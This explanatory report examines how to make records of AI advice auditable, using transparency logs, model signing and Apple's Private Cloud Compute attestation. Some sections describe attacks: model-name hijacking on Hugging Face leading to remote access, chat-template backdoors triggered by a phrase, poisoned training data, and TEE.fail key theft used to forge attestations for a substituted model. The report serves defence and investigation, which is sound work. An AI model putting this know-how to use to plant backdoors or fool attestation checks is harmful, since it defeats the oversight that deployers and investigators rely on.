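Witnesses are still scarce. In April 2026 Google was running witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another that the company plans to keep running, but nobody is on call if it fails. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing and a staging witness. Custodians in different places hold fifteen purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitnesses. But transparency.dev acknowledges that one team at Google is behind them all, so a quorum drawn only from those fifteen would depend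 heavily on that team. The ministry could probably find enough witnesses for a trial. For evidence that has to withstand an inquiry, it would do better to recruit a few institutions of its own, such as a national archive, a university and an audit office.

### Logs without a waiting period

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run in the cloud. Each log had a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, which readers sometimes overloaded by trying to download everything. Operators responded by limiting download rates, which slowed the monitors for whom the logs exist. Several important logs also missed their 24-hour deadline, which can lead browser makers to stop trusting a log.

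Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, proposed a new log format in 2023. The operator stores the tree as fixed files, or tiles, of 256 entries or hashes each. Readers can copy the tiles from ordinary file storage, so there is no database to overload. The operator waits until a certificate is in the tree before returning the timestamp, which adds a small delay to each submission but removes the merge delay. The timestamp now also gives the entry's position in the log.

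The new arrangement seems the better model for AI advice, because an answer could arrive with its place in the log already fixed. Under the old one, an official could have read the steel-pipe answer at ten in the morning with only a promise that it would be in the log by ten the next day.

Let's Encrypt made its old logs read-only in December 2025, as announced in McPherrin's *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* (2025), and now runs only the new kind. In *Static CT Logs*, a March 2026 message to a mailing list, Vasily found that most of the new logs ran on one of two programs, Sunlight and TesseraCT, so a bug in either could affect many of them. IPng Networks has already had to retire a log because of a bug in TesseraCT.

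The next certificate format may merge the certificate with its log entry. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large. One standard scheme needs 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common scheme today, and every certificate carries several signatures. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, gives this size as the reason for a new design. Let's Encrypt explains that such a certificate cannot exist outside the Merkle tree, so a CA cannot skip logging it. Chrome and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, are testing the format on real connections.

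### Twelve certificates for one address

Witnesses and proofs establish only that the log's operator has behaved correctly, not that the entries are true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget to check the entries because the log already feels verified. Cloudflare runs a certificate log and sells monitoring to its customers, yet for a year and a half it missed false certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of its own best-known addresses.

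Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at 1.1.1.1 to turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Some connect over an encrypted link and first check a certificate to make sure they have reached Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong addresses while testing the system. It revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven lasted between nine days and more than three months.

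All twelve certificates were in the public logs, where anyone could have found them. The first known public mention was a Hacker News post on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports over the next two days, until a message to the Certificate Transparency mailing list reached the right team on the morning of 3 September. The company declared an incident about an hour later, used the logs to list nine certificates within another fifteen minutes, and asked Fina to revoke them. Fina had revoked the last one by the following morning.

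Cloudflare admitted to three failures. Its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses, like these. It also lacked the filters its staff would have needed to keep up with alerts for the company's many names and certificates. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

It called the detection "a lucky one" for a different reason. Fina logged its test certificates even though most programs that look up addresses, unlike browsers, don't require logging. An attacker who had stolen Fina's key could have issued an unlogged certificate for 1.1.1.1 and used it against any of those programs that trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not. Fina's explanation reads almost as if the mistake had been publishing the certificates, but Cloudflare replied that it was signing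 them.

The logs also could not show whether anyone had used the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. Cloudflare searched old routing records for signs that someone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 and found none, but it probably could not have detected an attacker on the path between a user and the service.

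### Which parts would work for the ministry

The tree, the short proofs, the witnesses and the signed timestamp would carry over to AI records with little change. The timestamp helps with completeness. If the official kept a signed receipt for the steel-pipe answer, the ministry could not later drop the entry without risk, because the official could ask for an inclusion proof and the ministry's failure to produce one would be evidence against it. Logs can also outlast their operators. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* describes a copy of a 2018 log that readers can verify from the files alone. The copy holds about 91 million entries in 61 gigabytes. At 3,600 records a day, the ministry would need 69 years to write that many.

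The tree is of limited use without the outsiders. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a log of this kind, built for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as the formula predicts. The system does not yet defend against a split view, or against someone with full control of the machine, who could rebuild the whole tree. These two attacks matter most for an inquiry into the ministry, because the ministry has full control of its own machines.

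Enforcement is harder to reproduce. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives CAs a strong reason to use the logs, but nobody rejects unlogged advice. The ministry could program its briefing screen to hide any answer without a witnessed receipt, but it could also remove that check, and an official could still ask another chatbot. Something like that may have happened in Birmingham, where the chief constable told MPs that his force did not use AI. A rule that the recipient imposed would be stronger. For example, a parliamentary committee could refuse any AI-assisted paper that came without receipts, although it would have to rely on the authors to say that they had used AI.

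The 1.1.1.1 case also shows how much Certificate Transparency depends on owners who can recognise false entries. Cloudflare had not ordered a certificate from Fina, so it needed only to see one to know that something was wrong. In a record of AI advice, an entry that wrongly gives the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent looks the same as a correct one, so somebody has to look up the tariff to find the error.

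Confidentiality makes this worse. Certificates are public, and a monitor can read them all. *VCT* (2026), which proposes verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, rejects a single public log partly because of users' privacy. It also notes that conversations fork for legitimate reasons, such as a user going back to ask something else, whereas two incompatible histories of a certificate log suggest fraud. The ministry can avoid the problem of forks by logging every answer, including abandoned ones, as a separate record. It could protect confidentiality by publishing only hashes, as Sigsum does, in 128-byte entries that would total about 170 megabytes a year. The proofs would still work, but someone who holds a briefing could only check that its hash was in the log, and nobody could read through the log looking for false answers.

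Some parts of a record have something like an owner who could check them. The official who asked the question knows when they asked it and what they typed. The publisher of a web page should know what the page said, and West Ham could have told the police at once that it had never played Maccabi Tel Aviv. If the ministry published a hash of the model weights with each answer, the model's developer could recognise a version it had never released. Apple already publishes hashes of the software on its AI servers in a public log. These checks could run automatically, and at 3,600 records a day they would have to, given how noisy alerts hampered Cloudflare's monitoring. Checking the model weights would also require the developer to publish the correct hashes first, under a name that nobody else can take over.

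## Signed model files and the reuse of abandoned names on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Programs can fetch a model from it using only the publisher's name and the model's name. When a publisher deletes its account, the publisher's name becomes available again. Whoever registers it next can upload a different model under the same model name, and programs that use the old names will get the replacement. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported this flaw in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

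A deletion is fairly easy to notice, because programs that use the model stop working until someone takes the name. A transfer is harder to notice, because the programs never stop working. Suppose one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new account. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's models.

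Suppose the ministry's briefing assistant runs an open-weight model, which the software downloads by name whenever staff rebuild the server. Each answer has a run record, a log entry listing the model, settings, instructions, retrieved passages, output and time. If the record identifies the model only by name, the entry for the steel-pipe answer gives the same name whether the server ran the original model or the replacement. Sealing the entry does not reveal which one ran, since the name is correct in both cases.

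Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two commercial platforms. Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, puts a green tick on some Hugging Face models to show that Google has verified they will run there. Several of these had publishers that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access. When Vertex AI deployed it, they got into the environment that hosted the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers removed the code after each test. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, and several vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data science site. They did not report that anyone else had used the method.

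The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily scan could still miss a name that someone re-registers within hours of its deletion. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they described no specific fix by either company and wrote that the risk remained.

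Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific saved version of a model, called a commit, as well as its name. A commit's identifier is a hash, so an attacker who takes over the name cannot supply different files under the same identifier, and the download fails. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy in storage the user controls. Both methods ensure that the ministry keeps getting the model it first chose, even if that model was a fake.

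### From a folder of files to a signature

A signature can connect model files to whoever released them. This is useful because the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) noted when it launched its signing software in April 2025. OpenSSF developed the software with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format. The format works with several kinds of key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure.

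1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. The developer, or an automated training job, proves its identity to Sigstore. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
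4. The software signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log. The developer publishes a proof of inclusion along with the model.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares each one with the manifest.

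The developer has no long-term key that could be stolen. The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the log entry shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. An investigator can use the manifest to identify which file changed, whereas a single hash of the whole folder would show only that something had changed.

Sigstore's log makes signatures public, but it does not stop an insider who can log in as the company from signing a model. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it says the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* tells developers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their own identity. It is risky to assume that they will, since Cloudflare overlooked false certificates for 1.1.1.1 for a year and a half. A model developer has an easier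 job than Cloudflare did, because it may sign only a few models a month and should recognise each one.

### Whose signature to accept

An attacker who takes over a name can also sign the replacement model. The signature will be valid for the attacker's identity, so the check will fail only if the user's software requires a different signer. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models therefore specify the email address the signer must have.

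The ministry should get that email address directly from IBM and save it in its own settings before the first download. If it copied the address from the model's page on Hugging Face, whoever took over the page could have changed it. Someone who buys a company's expired domain might also be able to recreate an old address and sign models with it.

Google (2023) argued that signing would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded an altered model under a name resembling the real developer's. It said the fake model would either fail the signature check or lead investigators to the attacker. In practice, the signature would lead them to an account, which the attacker might have opened recently under a false name.

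Under IBM's instructions, the checking program ignores two paths that the version-control software uses for its own records. Anything on an ignored path can change without causing the check to fail, so an auditor should record the exact command that the ministry ran as well as its result.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends the OpenSSF format. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), NVIDIA has used it to sign every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI also states that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, which is true only if the model is signed and the user checks the signature against the right identity.

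### When the distributor is compromised

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It also says the company verified that its own software packages and container images were clean. The finding on models is weaker than the one on packages, because "no evidence of tampering" depends on how much evidence the investigators had.

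A later summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the intruder had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to shipped code, and no write to a database from the machines it examined. Neither finding rules out changes made from machines it did not examine. The company has since corrected parts of its account, including how long the intrusion lasted, but none of the corrections listed in the summary concerns the models.

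If the ministry used a signed model, it could check the files again instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation. If the model was unsigned, the ministry could compare the current files with a copy or a hash from before July. Without a signature, an earlier copy or a hash, it would have to rely on what Hugging Face reported.

### The parts that are not weights

A model's folder contains more than its weights, and changes to the other files can alter the answers too.

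| Part | What it does | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered pieces | Give the model different numbers for the same question |
| Chat template | Arranges the instructions, passages and question in the layout that the model learned in training | Leave text out or add some |
| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and defaults, such as how much randomness to use | Make answers erratic or cut them short |
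| Quantised copy | Stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine | Shift nearly every weight slightly |

Tests of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how much the chat template matters. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of the model's tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a search. The test used vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The software could read only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls. The developer who investigated found three mismatches between the model's chat template and vLLM. In one, vLLM failed to pass on a setting that makes the template mark the start of the model's turn. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the weights had not changed. In a briefing assistant that searches by tool calls, such a failure could leave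 the model to answer without any documents.

An attacker can also alter a template to cause harm. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that altered templates could cut a model's average accuracy from 90 to 15 per cent on questions containing a trigger phrase, without changing the model's weights.

A hash of the weights would have matched in both cases. Signing the whole folder detects an altered template, but it would not have detected the Kimi K2 problem, which arose between the template and the serving software. The ministry should therefore include the version of that software in each run record. Better still, it could record the final text the model received, after the template had arranged it. An investigator could then see any missing or added text.

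Quantised copies of a model store each weight in fewer bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The developer's signature on the original cannot cover a quantised copy, because the copy is a different file with different numbers in it. Developers typically release only the full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the quantised copies that people run. In April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for such copies, according to Fogel and colleagues. Each GGUF file also contains a chat template, and Hugging Face does not check that it matches the developer's original.

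Those 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 different templates. A small team could probably review them all and publish the hashes of the safe ones. It would be simpler for the ministry to download the signed original, make its own quantised copy and sign that.

It would also have to sign the embedding model and the operators' standing instructions, neither of which comes with the language model. A different embedding model could change which eight passages the assistant retrieves, and only the ministry can vouch for the instructions.

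### Recording how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim might give the model's score on a test. Each claim comes from a named party, and users decide which parties to trust. If a party makes a false claim, users can stop trusting it, and the signature prevents it from denying that it made the claim.

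CoSAI recommends a new signature every time someone changes a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or quantising it. It also recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. It sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs the model files. At the second, it also links the signatures of related models, and at the third, it keeps detailed records that software can check against its policies.

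Linked records would help the ministry if its model passed through several hands. Here is a possible history, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Step | Hash of the model going in | Hash of the model coming out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | | 5f20 |
| The ministry fine-tunes it on old briefings | 5f20 | 9d47 |
| A contractor quantises it | 9d47 | e6a3 |
| The server loads it | e6a3 | |

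If the contractor's record gave 72bb as the input hash, someone must have replaced the model between the second and third steps. But if the contractor altered the weights while quantising them, the records would still match, because e6a3 would be the correct hash of the altered copy. The ministry could repeat the quantisation and compare the results, if the software gives exactly the same output each time.

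*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that is designed to detect this kind of tampering as it happens. Each step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Software in the environment hashes every input and output, including the program that does the work, and signs the record with a key that the environment generated. If the contractor used a modified quantising program, its hash would not match the expected one. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its training data. The records go into a public log built on Rekor, the software behind Sigstore's own log.

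Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning two models. One was BERT, an older language model, and the other was a reranker, which sorts retrieved passages by relevance and could well be part of a briefing assistant. The records added less than 8 per cent overhead to training. The tests were preliminary, and both models are much smaller than one that writes briefings. Large models train mainly on graphics processors, and hardware attestation for these was still hard to integrate when the paper was written.

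Atlas also trusts whoever runs the log, which may be the company that sells the model. Certificate Transparency treats its log operators as untrusted. An inquiry that had to rely on an Atlas log should check that independent witnesses had signed the log's roots.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose somebody publishes web pages that falsely give the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent, and the developer collects them as training data. The model learns the false figure. The developer then hashes the model's files, signs the manifest and enters the signature in the log. The ministry's checks all succeed because nobody has altered the model since the developer signed it.

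Google (2025) says that users can trust a signed model, assuming "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This condition is not enough, because in the steel-pipe case the infrastructure worked correctly and the fault was in the data. Google had acknowledged in 2023 that a signature leaves some questions about a model unanswered, and proposed adding records of how the developer built it.

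Such records would help somewhat. Atlas would show which dataset the developer used and could reveal changes made after the developer first hashed it. But if the false pages were already there, the poisoned dataset would match the expected hash. An investigator would still have to find a few pages among perhaps billions and show that they caused the answer.

The signature narrows the search by ruling out anyone who handled the files after the developer signed them, including Hugging Face, unless they could also sign as the developer. It also makes a recall possible. If the developer discovers the poisoning a year later and announces the affected model's hash, the ministry can search its run records for that hash and list every briefing the model produced. If the records contained only the model's name, the ministry might have to review every briefing.

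For this reason, CoSAI's claim that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is puzzling. A signature shows that changes someone else made later were not the developer's. If the model was already poisoned when the developer signed it, the same signature is good evidence against the developer.

### The signed file and the running one

A successful check shows only what was on the disk at that moment. If the ministry verifies the model on Monday and somebody replaces the file on Tuesday, a server that restarts on Wednesday will load the replacement. CoSAI therefore recommends checking the files after downloading them and again just before loading them into memory. A modern server can probably hash 14 gigabytes in less than a minute, so the second check adds little delay.

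Checking the signature protects the ministry against an outsider who can replace the model file but cannot alter the checking program. It does not protect an inquiry against the ministry, because the ministry controls both the checking program and the program that loads the model. Its staff could verify the signed file and then load another, or load the signed file but send some questions to a cheaper model. Serving software can also override parts of a signed model, such as its chat template. In all these cases the log would show a successful check and the correct hash.

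Many departments never have a model file to check. DBT's Redbox used Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. The department sent its text to a remote service, so it had to trust the supplier about which model ran. To check, it would need evidence from the supplier's machines of what they had loaded. Apple has tried to provide such evidence for its own AI servers.

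## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attesting what runs on the server

An iPhone or Mac can send requests that are too demanding for its own AI models to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service that Apple announced in June 2024. Apple built PCC to protect its customers' privacy, so it needed a way for the device to check what software the server was running. An investigator may want to know the same thing about a supplier's server months later.

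The ministry could not have moved its briefing assistant to PCC in early 2026, because Apple offered outside developers no way to use it. But the ministry's officials may use PCC without knowing it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested Apple's writing and mail features and found that "Summarize" used PCC while "Proofread" ran on the device. The device routes requests to PCC without informing the user, and no setting keeps everything local. Suppose an official's Mac summarises an email about steel pipe and gives the duty as 15 per cent instead of 5. If an inquiry later asked whether a cloud AI was involved, the official might say no in good faith, unaware that the Mac had used PCC.

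### How a distant server identifies its software

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine has loaded. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, explains the exchange between client and server. A typical exchange has five steps, including the server's start-up.

1. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, beginning with code built into the hardware. The hardware combines each hash with the previous result, so that after piece $s_i$ the running value is $m_i = H(m_{i-1}, H(s_i))$. This works like the ministry's hash chain. Engineers call it measured boot, and the resulting values are the measurements.
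2. The processor holds a private key that no software can read. The processor's maker has issued a certificate for the matching public key.
3. When a client asks, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurements and a public encryption key that belongs to this server.
4. The client checks the maker's certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with those it is willing to accept.
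5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its request with the server's encryption key and sends it.

The signed statement has to cover the encryption key. Otherwise, a server could present a genuine statement about one machine and get the client to encrypt its request for another.

Many attested servers also use a trusted execution environment, in which the processor blocks all software outside the environment, even the operating system, from part of the memory. In many designs, the processor also encrypts that part. Current versions from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia extends the protection to graphics processors. Apple uses its own chips and instead locks down the entire server. Administrators have no remote login or debugging tools, and the server runs only code that Apple has signed.

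### Encrypting only to software on a public list

A phone cannot judge a measurement without something to compare it with. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, describes an append-only public log containing the measurements of every production release. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule as

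$$A(B) = \text{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \land m(B) \in \mathcal{L}$$

where $B$ is the server's program, $m(B)$ is its measurement and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log. The device sends the request only if the attestation is valid and the measurement is in the log.

Apple could still write a bad release, but using it would leave a permanent entry in the public log unless Apple showed its victims a different version of the log. Researchers can check the log's consistency with tools from Apple. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run code that the server's attestation does not cover, according to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

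Apple promises to publish the program files for each release within 90 days of logging it, so the official's Mac might send a request to software that no outsider has yet examined. This delay matters less to an inquiry, which will often begin after the files are published. Its experts can then download and examine the release that produced the summary, provided that somebody kept the measurement.

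### Which model wrote the summary

Apple has publicly promised less about the model than about the software. In its 2024 post, Apple commits to logging the measurements of "all code running on PCC", but it says only that the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. That protection should stop an intruder from replacing the weights, but it would not stop Apple from approving new ones, and Apple does not promise in the post to add a public log entry when it approves them.

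Each request names a model. Dittmar and colleagues found a way to send their own questions to PCC, and their requests named "instruct_server_v1.base". This label shows which model the device asked for, but it could stay the same while the weights behind it changed, as with the reused names on Hugging Face.

Apple's Security Guide for PCC has a separate chapter on runtime settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that affect how a server behaves after it has started. The chapter is listed in a copy of the guide's contents page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Husain and Nguyen, who cite the guide, say a reviewer must examine model weights, configuration and assets without code as well as ordinary code. An investigator can therefore treat a PCC attestation as good evidence of the software release, but should not assume that it identifies the model version.

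Apple's research tools do not fill this gap, because they let anyone run the server software on a Mac but only with demonstration models. The best outside evidence comes from the model's answers. Dittmar and colleagues ran thousands of test questions between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated some of them to check that the model had not changed and got the same results, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January. The matching results suggest that the model stayed the same, but a small change to the weights might not have affected those answers.

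Apple could log a hash of the weights with each release, so that an inquiry could establish which version the server had loaded.

### What an approved program can still do

A client can know which program ran without knowing what it did. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two small image-processing servers on their own computers. Both converted photographs and returned them, but one also secretly kept enough data to reconstruct a small version of each picture. They entered both programs in a test log and had a client check them by the rule above.

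The client accepted both servers, and the two returned byte-for-byte identical files for all 27 test photographs. For each photograph, the dishonest server kept about 48 kilobytes of data as a gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step would make to a model. For the kind of model the researchers used, dividing one part of the gradient by another recovers the input, in this case a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph, accurate to within rounding error. When the researchers removed the dishonest program from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the check was working.

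They simulated the hardware key, did not use Apple's software, and do not claim that Apple keeps such data. But the argument applies to advice as well as photographs. If Apple had logged a release that sent long emails to a cheaper model, that release would pass the same check.

The two programs had different measurements, but the client only checked whether each program was in the log. An investigator with the saved measurement could identify which program had run and then examine it. A stricter client could also accept only releases that a trusted party has reviewed, as AI Engineer suggests.

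The review is hard because Apple publishes the compiled programs but only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues report that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to confirm that the two match. The published source includes a check of the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but this check seems to have been switched off in the live service. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the servers still processed the request. Apple acknowledged their findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

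Apple is still more open than its closest rivals. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares designs for private AI services, found that Google and Anthropic had published neither the programs nor the source code for theirs.

### Who vouches for the hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. Apple designs the chips for its own PCC servers, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. *OpenPcc* marks PCC down because Apple both runs the service and vouches for it. If someone at Apple certified a key that was not inside a genuine server, a customer's device could not independently detect this.

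To make this difficult, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution, then seals the server and switches on a tamper detector. The server gets a certificate only after several teams have checked it again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process.

Ernst & Young also audited how Apple set up and checked these servers in the year to April 2026 (Apple, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2026). Apple says these examinations did not evaluate the performance or integrity of its AI services. An inquiry could therefore cite the audit as support for the keys but not for the summary.

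In June 2026 Apple began running some PCC work on Google Cloud, using hardware it does not make itself. The servers use Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that would interest an investigator.

- Any component that could leak users' data if compromised needs attestation from at least two roots of trust, meaning hardware from independent makers that each vouch for the software. Somebody with a stolen Intel key could not forge the whole attestation alone.
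- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. If outsiders can consult it, an investigator could check whether the machine in a saved attestation belonged to PCC on the day in question.

Apple chose which components the two-root rule covers based on their risk to privacy. The rule probably also covers the software that runs the model, since that software has to read the user's text.

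Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. As Husain and Nguyen point out, the extra makers do not stop an approved program from misusing the data it receives, and users now have to trust more companies. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so an investigator with an attestation from July 2026 would need to find out which protections were working at the time.

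### A service that keeps no evidence

Apple requires PCC to delete a user's data after returning the response, with no exception for logging or debugging. Each server encrypts its data storage with random keys that it discards whenever it restarts. An outside company relays the requests so Apple does not see the sender's network address, and the tokens that authorise a request do not identify the user. If the steel-pipe inquiry asked Apple for the ten o'clock summary, Apple should have nothing to hand over and no way to tell which request came from the ministry.

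*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts this as an advantage, because nobody can use a subpoena to get users' questions from the provider. But investigators lose a source of evidence that other AI services may offer. AI Engineer mentions a court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, an obligation that ended in September 2025. A similar order to Apple would produce nothing about past requests.

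The only copy is therefore on the user's device. Mac users can create an Apple Intelligence Report, which lists the requests that their Mac has sent to PCC. The report covers the last 15 minutes by default, and the user can change this to the last seven days or turn the report off. The Mac exports the report as a JSON text file, which other programs can easily read.

With the default setting, the official would have to export the report by 10:15 to keep a record of the steel-pipe request. The seven-day setting would still be far too short for an inquiry that opens six weeks later. Switching to the longer setting after noticing the mistake might not help, because Apple warns that the report may be empty if the Mac has sent no requests since the change. An empty report is therefore weak evidence that nobody used PCC.

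Apple's support page does not list what the file records about each request. The Security Guide's contents page describes an appendix on the report as covering "the transparency data available on client devices", which suggests that the file includes evidence about the servers as well as the user's text.

The official could also edit the file in any text editor. The ministry should therefore export reports on a fixed schedule, at least weekly, and on the same day put each file's hash in a log with outside witnesses. It would also have to keep the files and protect them, since they may contain confidential emails. This would create the sort of archive of users' requests that Apple designed PCC to avoid, although the ministry would hold it instead of Apple.

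Even a perfectly preserved attestation would cover only the server's software and encryption key, not the summary. The official's Mac has good reason to believe that the reply came from the attested server, because only that server could decrypt the request. But the inquiry did not take part in the exchange and would have to trust the Mac's copy, where somebody could have saved a genuine attestation next to an invented summary.

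Apple has solved this problem for photographs with Apple Reference Image, announced in September 2026, which helps people prove that a picture came from a real camera. Husain and Nguyen write that the camera's sensor signs the raw image, then PCC checks that signature, produces the finished picture and obtains a final signature. A similar signature covering the email, the summary and the server's measurements would let the ministry show an inquiry which software had produced the 15 per cent. Some designs for signed run records work this way.

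### TEE.fail and the makers' reply

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner already has. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* describes a setup that cost under $1,000, using parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand.

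Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack defeats the latest protections from all three makers, but the effects differ.

| Maker | What the researchers did | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel rated as fully up to date | Sign an attestation for any software, with no protection running |
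| AMD | Extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine | Sign data as if it came from that program |
| Nvidia | Presented another computer's genuine attestation as their own | Run AI software unprotected while appearing to pass the check |

The researchers also said they had obtained attestation keys "in some cases", in a statement about both Intel and AMD quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Their summary gives a full account only of how they obtained Intel's keys.

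The Intel result matters most for model substitution. With a stolen key, the ministry could run a cheap model on an ordinary server and produce a valid attestation for the expensive model it had promised to use.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that an update could not correct the weakness in current processors.

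The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts its guards. It is little help to an inquiry into the ministry's own server, because the ministry controls the server room. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in several blockchain projects, which used these environments so that users would not have to trust whoever ran the machines.

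To avoid relying on a single company, *OpenPcc* combines Intel and Nvidia hardware and lets outsiders rebuild all its software from source. This addresses the criticism of Apple, but the design depends on two of the makers whose attestations Chuang and colleagues defeated.

Their summary did not include PCC on Apple's own chips. PCC on Google Cloud uses both Intel and Nvidia hardware, and Apple says it does not rely on that hardware's protections alone. The two-root rule should stop an outsider who has only a stolen Intel key. But Google makes the Titan chip and also has physical access to the Intel processors, so a Titan and Intel pair would be less independent than it looks. Apple has not said which pairs it uses.

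### Later defences

A proper fix is probably years away. In September, Sakurai (2026) argued in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for one was unrealistic, because processor makers would have to change how their chips encrypt memory. Intel's older processors for home computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued that version, partly because of its effect on performance.

Recent defences instead try to show who has custody of a machine. AMD can issue special keys to cloud companies so that an attestation shows which company's server it came from. Intel lets owners sign a certificate for each of their machines. Sakurai's design does something similar for processors from several makers. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the client checks that identifier against the one in the attestation. In Sakurai's tests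 on Intel hardware, this check added about five milliseconds.

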